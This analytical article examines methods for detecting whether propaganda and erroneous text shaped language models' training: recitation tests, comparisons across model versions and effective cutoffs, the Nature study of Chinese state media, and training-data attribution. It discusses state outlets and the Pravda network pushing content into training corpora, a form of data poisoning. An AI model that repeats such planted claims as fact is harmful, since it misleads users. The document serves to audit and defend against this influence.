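The problem will be worse for the Pravda network because it publishes nothing original. If a newer model recites one of its articles, the model may have learned the text from the news agency or Telegram channel that the network copied. Translation errors can help identify the source. VIGINUM found a French article, machine-translated from the Russian news agency TASS, that called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". A model that produced the same error in the same sentence would probably have learned it from the network or from something that copied the network. But another site might have put the TASS report through the same translation software, so an auditor would want to find several different errors.

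A failed recitation is much weaker evidence about what Llama was trained on than a successful one. Llama reproduced none of the archived pages of Reliable Russian News (RRN), but Common Crawl might have captured many of them only once or twice, whereas it captured the RT article repeatedly. For a fair comparison, DFRLab would need to match RRN and RT articles on length, date and number of captures. If Llama still recited the RT articles but not the RRN ones, Meta's filters would be the more likely explanation.

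Recitation also does not show that a model would assert the claim in conversation. Llama may have memorised a well-known fact-check as thoroughly as the RT article, and it would continue whichever one it was given. Meta released a chat version of the same model, so DFRLab could have asked both versions a plain question about American laboratories in Ukraine, with search off and enough repetitions to allow for chance.

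## A nonsense phrase dated by comparing model versions

A recitation test can show that one model learned a text. Comparing a series of models can also give a rough date for when the text entered the training data, and a clue to which corpus carried it. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, looked for the phrase in models released over several years. Nobody planted it, so the case raises no questions about motive, only about how the phrase entered the training data and what effect it had.

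### Where the phrase came from

The phrase seems to have arisen twice, through unrelated mistakes. The journal Bacteriological Reviews printed its articles in two columns, and the software that digitised two of its 1950s papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the full phrase in English. The likely cause was a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

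The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it by April 2025. A Russian chemist had flagged it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research. Investigators treat odd phrases like this as possible signs of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research papers.

### Which models completed it

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers and checked whether they continued with the nonsense term or with something sensible.

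| Model | Completed the phrase | Main training text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | No | Wikipedia and books |
| GPT-2 (2019) | No | Web pages that Reddit users linked to |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes, consistently | Mostly Common Crawl |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (2024) | Yes | Not public |

Snoswell and colleagues concluded from developers' disclosures about their training data that Common Crawl was the "most likely vector". The inference is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination and did not report finding the phrase in the archive. GPT-3 also trained on other material that the older models lacked. Searching for the phrase in C4, a public corpus that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 release, would be a more direct test.

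The main finding is convincing, since the phrase has almost no legitimate use and a model that prefers it very probably learned it from someone's mistake. The dating is weaker because GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models retain rare text better. GPT-2's training data may therefore have contained the phrase without the model learning it. BERT's failure is even weaker evidence, because BERT fills in missing words and isn't built to continue a text.

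It is also unclear which model "GPT-3" was. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, more than a year before the investigation came out. Unless the team ran its tests earlier, it probably used one of the replacements. The article's screenshot shows one of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for which the phrase was 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative. OpenAI has not published that model's training data, which weakens the argument about Common Crawl.

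The test also had no control phrase. A good one would be an equally odd phrase, such as "vegetative light microscopy", that a search had not found in open corpora. If GPT-3 had completed a similar snippet with the control phrase, its answers in the test would reflect how it handles strange scientific prose, not something it had learned.

### Difference-in-differences

Adding controls turns a before-and-after comparison into an estimate of an effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and they use it when a policy reaches one group of people but not another. Here the tester needs an older model, whose knowledge cutoff falls before the text appeared, and a newer one, whose cutoff falls after. The tester asks both about the target claims and about matched control claims, which resemble the targets but which nobody published before the newer cutoff. If *T₁* and *T₂* are the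 shares of answers in which the older and newer models repeat the target claims, and *C₁* and *C₂* are the same shares for the controls, the estimated effect is

D = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The change in the controls is an estimate of how much the targets would have changed anyway. In the notation of the opening section, *p₁* is *T₂*, and the estimate of *p₀* is *T₁* + (*C₂* − *C₁*).

Suppose a tester takes 40 controls and 40 false stories that a propaganda site published between the two cutoffs, and asks each model about every story 25 times with search off. The numbers in this example are invented.

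| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target stories | 6% | 15% | +9 points |
| Control stories | 5% | 9% | +4 points |

Comparing only the two versions would give an effect of 9 points, and comparing only the two groups of stories in the newer model would give 6. The first figure includes a 4-point rise in the newer model's agreement with false stories in general, and the second includes the one point by which the targets started higher. The difference-in-differences estimate excludes both and is 9 − 4 = 5 points.

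The estimate is also uncertain. If the change varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of *D* is √(20²/40 + 20²/40), or about 4.5 points. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so an effect of 5 points could be due to chance. With 200 stories in each group, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

This calculation assumes that, without the text, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, but a tester can check whether it is plausible by running the same calculation on two models that both predate the text. If *D* is far from zero for those models, the controls are a poor match.

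*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how an unmatched comparison can mislead. A model answered none of 324 questions about drugs that the US regulator approved in 2024–2026, but 53% of those about household drugs. This gap looked like a knowledge cutoff. However, the model also answered none of 35 questions about the space company Rocket Lab's launches after 2024 and none of 14 about earlier ones, and it couldn't name winners of the Abel Prize, a mathematics award, as far back as 2016. Obscurity explained these results at least as well as date, so controls have to be as obscure as the targets.

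### What else changes between versions

A new version usually differs from the old one in its data mix, size, post-training and search tools as well as its cutoff. Switching search off removes the difference in search tools. The controls account for changes that affect both groups equally, such as a general increase in caution, but not for changes that affect one group more.

Post-training could do this if a developer taught the newer model to rebut Russian propaganda. The model would repeat fewer of the target stories, while its answers to control stories on topics such as Brazilian football would stay the same. *D* could then be zero or negative even if the model had learned the propaganda in pretraining. Control stories about the same war and politicians would reduce the problem.

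Differences in model size are harder to control for. A larger model may learn rare claims that a smaller one missed in the same corpus, and unpublished controls can't reveal this. The tester therefore also needs false stories that were online well before both models' cutoffs. If the newer model repeats many more of those too, it is probably just better at retaining obscure text.

The newer model's training data may also include genuine coverage of the claims. Anyone testing "vegetative electron microscopy" on a recent model has to allow for the articles that exposed it, and Retraction Watch notes that the Spanish newspaper El País mentioned the phrase as early as 2023. A false report that Russian troops had taken a village may even have come true by the later cutoff. The tester should drop such stories, prefer ones that fact-checkers ignored, and count answers that endorse a claim separately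 from those that only report it.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

The method also depends on knowing which models could have read the text. Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that it can be years away from the date of what a model knows best. They measured this "effective cutoff" through perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model assigns probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, it is

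perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they looked for the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity, meaning the text was most predictable to the model.

Models trained on the Pile had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in that corpus. The RedPajama models trained on a copy from March 2023, yet their perplexity was lowest for versions from around mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were older than 2023. Recent Common Crawl releases contain many old pages, and deduplication software often misses slightly different copies. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it that other sites had copied.

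Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token, which most commercial chatbots don't reveal. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) showed how to test closed models with questions about the news instead. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict. A language model then scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

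| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

An early drop doesn't prove that a developer misstated the cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so any corpus contains less about its last few months than about earlier periods. Refusals can also produce a drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, but a model that declines to answer may still have learned about them. Asking the model for its cutoff isn't reliable either, since Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) separates what models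 know from what they claim to know, and lists no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

These errors mostly push *D* towards zero. A model can't have learned from text that appeared after its release, so the older model is usually a safe baseline, but the newer one may have been trained on much less of the target text than its stated cutoff implies. Before testing any propaganda, the tester should therefore check that the newer model can answer ordinary questions about news from the same months.

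### When the older model is gone

The comparison only works while the older model is available, and companies regularly withdraw old models. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for many models, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A blog post, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that date is right, outsiders can no longer repeat the test in Snoswell and colleagues' screenshot.

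Telling a new model to pretend its knowledge ends earlier is a poor substitute for testing an older model. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that such instructions work fairly well when a question asks directly for information from after the pretended cutoff, but much less well when that information affects the answer only indirectly. Auditors are better off saving a model's answers while it is still available, or using models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw from people who have downloaded them.

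### Comparing saved copies of one model

Researchers who control the training, or have its records, can avoid most of these problems. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied difference-in-differences to copies of the same model saved throughout training. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published these copies and the order of the training data.

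The target was a group of passages that the model read at a known step *g*, and the control was a set of passages that it never trained on. If *Y* is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a group of passages, the memorisation remaining at a later step *c* is

(Y_c − Y_{g−1}) for the trained passages − (Y_c − Y_{g−1}) for the untrained passages

This is the same formula as before, with the model's probabilities in place of shares of answers. The assumption of parallel trends is easier to defend here because both groups come from the same corpus, and the versions can't differ in size, design or post-training. The formula also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which is hardly in doubt.

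Lesci and colleagues tracked 14,300 trained passages and 2,000 untrained ones. The model memorised every group of passages to some degree just after training on it, but for many groups no detectable effect remained at the end of the first pass through the data. The groups trained on last left the strongest traces, and larger models memorised more and for longer. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion weights, and the method measures only memory for wording. Even so, the results suggest that a model doesn't necessarily retain everything in its corpus. They also imply that the order of the training data, which commercial developers don't publish, could determine whether a few propaganda pages leave any trace.

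Other researchers have built series of models that differ mainly in their cutoffs, which allows a much cleaner comparison than GPT-2 against GPT-3. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT, a series running from 1999 to 2024 in which each model trained only on text available at its date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), versions tuned to follow instructions correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about major events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later ones. *Rewriting History* (2025) edits the pretraining data itself and measures how the model's behaviour changes, but cautions that the edited feature may not be the only cause.

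### A comparison for the Pravda network

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind for Pravda content. But DFRLab's count of archived English pages rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, a jump that would suit such a comparison well.

The stated cutoffs of GPT-4o (October 2023) and GPT-5 (September 2024) both predate the rise, so comparing these models would be a poor test of the network's effect, though it would be a good check on parallel trends. The newer model in the main comparison would need a cutoff well after November 2025. Ideally, both models would come from the same developer and have published weights.

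This test could have better controls than most because, according to DFRLab, the English site has been adding pages much faster than Common Crawl has archived them. A tester could compare false stories that the crawler captured with ones it missed from the same site and weeks. Both groups would have the same style and subjects and come from the same Telegram channels and state outlets. If newer models repeated the captured stories more often than the missed ones, and older models did not, the network's own pages would be the most likely cause. This test would not cover pages that developers collect with their own crawlers. Common Crawl may also favour stories with more links, so the tester should match the groups on how widely other sites had carried each story.

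The network's expansion allows another comparison. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* dates the network's first country-specific sites to the summer of 2023, when it focused on Poland, Germany and France. Many more followed in April 2024 and between October 2024 and January 2025. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 could have been trained on the German site but not on the sites that opened that April. A tester could compare that model with an earlier and a later one, using their answers in the languages of the older and newer sites. This design is weaker, because a model can learn a claim in one language and repeat it in another, and the operators may have started with countries where Russian state media were already active.

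A result near zero would be hard to interpret, because the developer may have filtered the pages out and a test with a few dozen stories could miss an effect of several points. The tester could reduce this uncertainty by running the same comparison on the base model, where post-training can't have hidden an effect, and by including several hundred stories that hardly anyone else had covered.

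## Chinese state media in training data: the six-study design

Comparing older and newer models works only for text with a known starting date. Chinese state media was online for years before anyone trained a large language model, so no older model can show what the answers would look like without it. Waight, Yang and colleagues compared languages instead in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). They reasoned that a model draws most heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should affect its Chinese answers about China more than its English ones.

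A difference between a model's answers in Chinese and English could have many causes, so the researchers gathered other evidence first. They searched an open corpus for text that the Chinese state had written or selected, checked whether commercial models could recite it, and trained a small model on it to see whether its answers changed. They then compared models' answers in Chinese and English, using their own questions and questions from real users. Finally, they made the same kind of comparison for 37 other countries.

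### Finding the state's wording in a corpus

The search used two collections of texts that came from the state. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, which some of the same researchers had traced in an earlier study to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. The team calls both collections "state-coordinated media". The researchers identified the scripted articles statistically, so some are probably misclassified.

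The researchers compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a filtered corpus built from Common Crawl. They cut every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences each pair of documents shared, using a score called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the score is

similarity = s / √(n₁ × n₂)

where *s* is the number of shared sequences and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the team counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles with 400 sequences each would therefore match if they shared 80. People writing independently rarely choose the same five words in a row that often. The threshold is low because web pages contain menus, advertisements and other stories. A page that includes a whole state article will still match unless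 it is more than 25 times as long as the article.

Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did. They often found that the paired documents shared no single subject, because many of the web pages combined several items. A match therefore means that a page contains stretches of the state's wording, but usually not that it reprints a state article.

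The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The method is therefore unlikely to have been just picking up ordinary Chinese phrasing, which would affect weather reports as much as pages about the Party Congress. The football rate is a little surprising, but some of those pages may carry a political story alongside the sports news, and some may be false matches.

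Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on that site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text with the same five-word method, they matched 0.13% of documents. The fairer ratio is therefore about 12 to one, which is still large.

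Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Some state text gets into the corpus because crawlers collect newspapers that had to print the scripts. The team thinks official wording more often gets in because other people reuse it across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked state outlets by web address would therefore miss most of this text.

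### Whether commercial models had read it

The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorisation, much as DFRLab did with Llama. They used lasso regression, a statistical method, to pick out 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the model's ending and the real one was below 0.4. Edit distance here is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

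The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the comparison phrases. Cutting the allowed edit distance to 0.2 roughly halved the rate for state phrases. The published examples of comparison phrases are mostly website disclaimers, which appear on a huge number of pages. The state phrases include slogans about Xi Jinping Thought and the "Four Confidences".

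A model might be able to finish a slogan without having memorised it, if the opening words allow only one ending. To test this, the team looked at how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX and calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the share of cases in which the opening has continuation *i*. Entropy is zero if the opening always continues in the same way. This was true of 44% of the comparison openings but only 6% of the state ones. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models still completed them at least as often. This largely answers the objection about guessing, though it doesn't show where the models met the phrases. Slogans also appear on university websites and in articles that criticise the Party.

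The researchers therefore tried longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and chose three consecutive sentences at random from each. The five models produced 50 near copies of 37 different passages. Claude Opus produced 26 of these copies, a rate of about 0.4% of the passages tested. The team wanted only to show that some recitation occurs, so a low rate is enough.

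Some of the 50 are weaker evidence than others. Four of the five models completed Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after a passenger jet caught fire at a Moscow airport. The prompt already described the accident, and the rest of the message is a standard expression of sympathy, so a model that had read other condolence messages from Xi could have written something close enough to count as a match. Other cases are much harder to explain that way, such as Claude Opus's almost perfect completion of a passage about training legal officials, with an edit distance that rounds to zero.

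### Training a small model on scripted news

To test whether training on state media changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies of the model each read one of three collections:

- scripted news, which the government had written
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, with the same broad topics, years and lengths
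- general Chinese web text from CulturaX, with similar lengths but without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every saved version the same post-training on 6,706 instruction examples, mostly in English. They asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the original Llama, which had received only the post-training.

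After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Unscripted news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text said it was. The model trained on unscripted news called China a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

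A single question can be misleading, though, so the evidence is the pattern across all 144 questions. For example, the model trained on general web text answered that local elections in China were fair and described a multi-party system. The most critical answer, that candidates might need government approval, came from the model trained on unscripted news.

The 80% figure shows how often an answer was more favourable, even slightly, but not by how much. The team also had GPT-4o judge each answer without comparing it with another, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

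### What the control collections rule out

General web text is a useful control because Llama 2 was so weak in Chinese that training on almost any Chinese text might have changed its answers. The web text did change them, so part of the shift probably comes from training on more Chinese of any kind. That does not explain the additional shift from scripted news.

The unscripted articles are the most important control. They came from the same set of newspapers as the scripted ones and matched them in year, length and broad topic. The difference between the two models therefore can't come from general news style, period or broad topic, and probably comes from something particular to the articles the government wrote.

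But the match is looser than it appears in the main text of the paper. The researchers merged 110 topics into broad groups, such as business and finance or local politics, and matched articles by year rather than by day. A scripted article about a Party meeting could therefore be paired with an unscripted one about a new bus route. The scripted articles may have shifted the model more both because they discussed leaders and Party doctrine more often and because of how they described them. Separating these effects would require pairs of articles about the same event, which could be hard to find if newspapers had to print the official version of the most important events.

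A full counterfactual would need Chinese reporting on the same events by journalists free of state control, and none of the collections contains any. The unscripted articles came from newspapers that also answered to the state, and censorship shapes much of the general Chinese web. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of scripting within a media system that the state already controls, and the effect of the whole system could be larger.

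The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect:

- Llama read the state's text last. Later text tends to leave stronger traces, as Lesci and colleagues found with Pythia.
- The additional training consisted entirely of scripted news, whereas state-coordinated wording appears in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.
- Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset it. A commercial model that has read far more Chinese should be harder to move.
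- The post-training was light and mostly in English. When the team translated the same instructions into Chinese, the effect of the additional pretraining became smaller. Commercial developers do much more post-training, often in several languages.

Waight and colleagues accept most of this and describe the result as a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. They also changed a setting that limits how much the additional training can alter the model, which made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model, but they used the same artificial training conditions.

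In the experiment, training on scripted news changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese almost as much as their shared characters would suggest, and it changed Korean answers somewhat less. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

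### Asking in Chinese and in English

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a particular leader was a dictator or whether a parliament was a "rubber stamp". Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. To hide which answer was which, the team translated one so that both appeared in the same language. The team had publicly preregistered the design, which limits the scope for choosing a flattering analysis later.

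The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for the 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries. So GPT-3.5 was not simply more flattering about everything in Chinese. The difference also makes it less likely that traces of translation led the assistants to prefer the Chinese answers.

In the supplementary material, the 52.8% average includes some questions on which the assistants leaned clearly towards the Chinese answer and others on which they leaned clearly towards the English answer. A larger test suggests that the lean depends on which country a question is about. The team asked four models 828 questions about six countries and used language models as judges. For questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer between 68.8% of the time (Claude Sonnet) and 88.2% (Claude Opus). The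 range was 53.5% to 77.8% for Russia and North Korea, and there was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human ratings changed the results little.

Users rarely ask chatbots questions like whether Mao was an autocrat, so the team repeated the test with real questions. It used 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. It added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

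The team estimates that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, users asked the chatbot to write something, such as an essay, in 46 and asked for information or an opinion in only 29. Chatbots may therefore spread official phrasing mostly through homework and work documents. Some users presumably wanted this phrasing, since a school essay on Party policy is supposed to sound favourable.

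### What else changes with the language

The gap between the two languages is real, but it has several possible causes besides state media. The team says its main task is to separate the state's influence from a general tendency for Chinese text to be more favourable to China, which might well exist without government interference. Censorship could also produce the gap by removing criticism from the Chinese web, even if no state articles entered the corpus. That would still be an effect of media control, but removing state media from the training data wouldn't fix it.

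Other possible causes have nothing to do with pretraining data. Developers may do most of their post-training in English, so that a model learns to handle political questions differently in each language. A model may infer from a question in Chinese what the user wants to hear and answer accordingly. Political terms such as "autocracy" can also carry different connotations in translation.

Flyingpenguin's blog post *State media control influences LLMs* argues that the researchers' criteria for Chinese propaganda fit American national stories in English sources just as well. This is a reasonable objection to treating English answers as a neutral baseline, because a gap between English and Chinese answers could come from English text being too harsh on China as well as from Chinese text being too kind. It doesn't affect the Llama experiment, which compared versions of one model answering in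 the same language.

A sharper test could compare a commercial model's answers in simplified characters, which most people in mainland China use, with its answers in traditional characters, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. The language would stay nearly constant, so if the answers in simplified characters were more favourable, a general difference between Chinese and English couldn't explain it. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because in the Llama experiment the effect of scripted news spread strongly from one script to the other.

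### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media shapes what models learn, similar gaps should appear in other countries where the press is not free. The researchers looked for languages with at least 70% of their speakers in a single country, so that one government's policies would strongly influence the available text. They also required that GPT-4o could translate the language reliably. Thirty-seven countries qualified, from Sweden and Estonia to Vietnam and Turkmenistan.

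The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the country's own language, and again used language models to judge which answer was more favourable. It compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government and leaders, relative to the answers in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers in the country's own language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

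This is a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which are in the index's worst category. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how well models handle their languages. A model that handles Turkmen poorly might default to bland, polite phrases. To check this, the team asked the models about the United States in the same languages. The answers were not more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom, so general blandness probably isn't the explanation.

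The same check with questions about China gave a less clear result. Answers in languages from countries with little press freedom also leaned somewhat towards China. State media in those countries may cover China favourably, which would fit the theory. But answers in these languages could also be milder about authoritarian governments in general, for some reason the study didn't measure.

The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the baseline, except for Claude Sonnet compared with Chinese. It held with most alternative measures of censorship and media freedom too. These alternative measures matter because the press freedom index covers journalists' safety and economic conditions as well as government control, so a country can score badly without a state propaganda system like China's.

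The results can't separate the effect of state praise from the effect of a lack of criticism. A free press often criticises its own government, and Waight and colleagues suggest that competition between outlets increases demand for negative news. Some of the difference between Sweden and Turkmenistan may therefore come from what Swedish journalists write rather than from anything the Turkmen government does.

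### Adding the evidence together

The researchers write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", and each has other possible explanations. They argue that the influence of state media control best explains all six studies together. The strength of this argument depends on whether different studies rule out different alternative explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
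|---|---|---|
| Commercial models never trained on the state's text | Several models recited long passages from scripted news | How much of it they trained on |
| Any additional Chinese text has the same effect | Scripted news moved Llama further than general web text did | General web text moved it too |
| Models flatter every country when they answer in Chinese | GPT-3.5 showed no overall gap for other countries | Answers about Russia and North Korea also leaned favourable |
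| Post-training differs between languages | All the Llama versions had the same post-training | Commercial models may not resemble Llama |
| The pattern is a peculiarity of Chinese | Similar gaps appeared in other countries with little press freedom | Those countries differ in other ways |

A simple calculation shows how much independent studies can add to one another. For each result, let *L* be how many times more likely it is if state media matters than if some rival explanation is true. The odds in favour of state media after all the results are then

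odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × …

This works only if each *L* takes account of the earlier results. Suppose the gap on the researchers' own questions is three times as likely if state media matters as if post-training were responsible. If post-training caused that gap, it would almost certainly cause one on real users' questions too, so the second result has an *L* close to 1. Together, the two results multiply the odds by about 3, not 9.

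On this reasoning, the test with real users' questions adds little evidence about the cause, although it shows that the gap isn't limited to artificial questions. The 37-country study adds more because it varies the country and the degree of press freedom, but it still compares languages. The corpus search, the recitations and the Llama experiment are valuable because they don't depend on a gap between languages. If post-training explained the whole gap in commercial models, there would be no particular reason to expect scripted news to move Llama in the same direction.

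The weakest step is the one from Llama to the commercial models. The experiment established a cause under artificial conditions. The audits found a pattern in real products, but nobody varied the amount of state media in a commercial model's training data to test what caused it. The six studies therefore make it likely that state media contributed to the gap, but they don't show how much. The abstract of the Nature paper states without qualification that media control "already influences the output" of language models. The same team's plain-language summary, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, more cautiously describes the research as "part of" the explanation for why answers differ between languages.

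Most of the original tests used models that were old by the time the paper appeared. The first GPT-3.5 answers date from November 2023, and the 37-country tests from early 2025. The researchers report that they replicated the memorisation, language and cross-country results on the newest models available at publication. This makes it less likely that the pattern was specific to one generation of models, but because the replications repeat the same designs, they can't establish whether state media is the cause. Readers can explore the data on the companion site, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

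A future test that found no gap would also be hard to interpret. Developers could internally translate every question into English or train models to answer consistently across languages. Either would hide the gap, but Waight and colleagues point out that powerful institutions would still influence the training data.

### Influence without a campaign

The government almost certainly wrote the scripted articles for Chinese newspaper readers, since they date from 2012 to 2022 and ChatGPT only became public at the end of November 2022. These findings are therefore not evidence that China has run a campaign aimed at language models. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", but they warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

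News coverage can blur this distinction. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes Sadeghi of NewsGuard on outlets that set out to infect AI models, immediately before describing the Nature study. He later explains that the researchers suspect no direct effort at manipulation, but a reader could easily conclude that the study confirms NewsGuard's claims about the Pravda network, which the study didn't examine.

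The Chinese case is also a poor guide to what the Pravda network could achieve through training. The researchers suggest that an institution will have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Chinese state media meets the first two conditions, since dozens of newspapers may print the same script on the same day and other websites reuse its wording for years.

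The Pravda network also publishes in bulk, but it copies from many sources and uses machine translation, so its wording is probably less consistent. If models are easier to influence in languages with less training data, the network's sites in smaller languages seem more likely to have an effect than its English site, as DFRLab guessed.

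## Tracing Wikipedia edits through training-data attribution

Waight and colleagues had to train several versions of Llama to find out how scripted news affects a model. A possible shortcut is training-data attribution, a family of methods for calculating how much particular training documents contributed to a particular output. In June 2026, three researchers used it to argue that volunteer Wikipedia editors had influenced how language models treat animal welfare.

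### The effect of removing one document

Training-data attribution is used to determine how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training data. The direct test is to remove the document and retrain the model, but this is impractical for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result instead. OLMoTrace only matches the wording of outputs to training text and does not estimate this effect.

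The estimate gives each training document *i* an importance *wᵢ*, which is 1 if the model trains on the document normally and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Let *f* be the finished model's loss on a test passage, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the passage. If every importance starts at 1, then

change in *f* from removing document *i* ≈ −∂f/∂wᵢ

The document's influence, ∂f/∂wᵢ, measures how the loss responds to a very small change in the document's importance. If it is −0.004, removing the document should raise the loss by about 0.004, which makes the passage about 0.4% less probable.

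Researchers using training-data attribution usually estimate the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the effects of removing each one, which assumes that the effects are additive. This estimate can be badly wrong when the corpus contains duplicates. If it contains 17 copies of an article, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though removing all 17 could change a lot.

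Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. Their version needs only the finished model and the documents:

influence of document *d* on question *q* ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per model weight, showing how the loss on a text would respond to a small change in that weight. *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes the method as needing too much computation to trace facts in language models, even with shortcuts.

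### Comparing gradients

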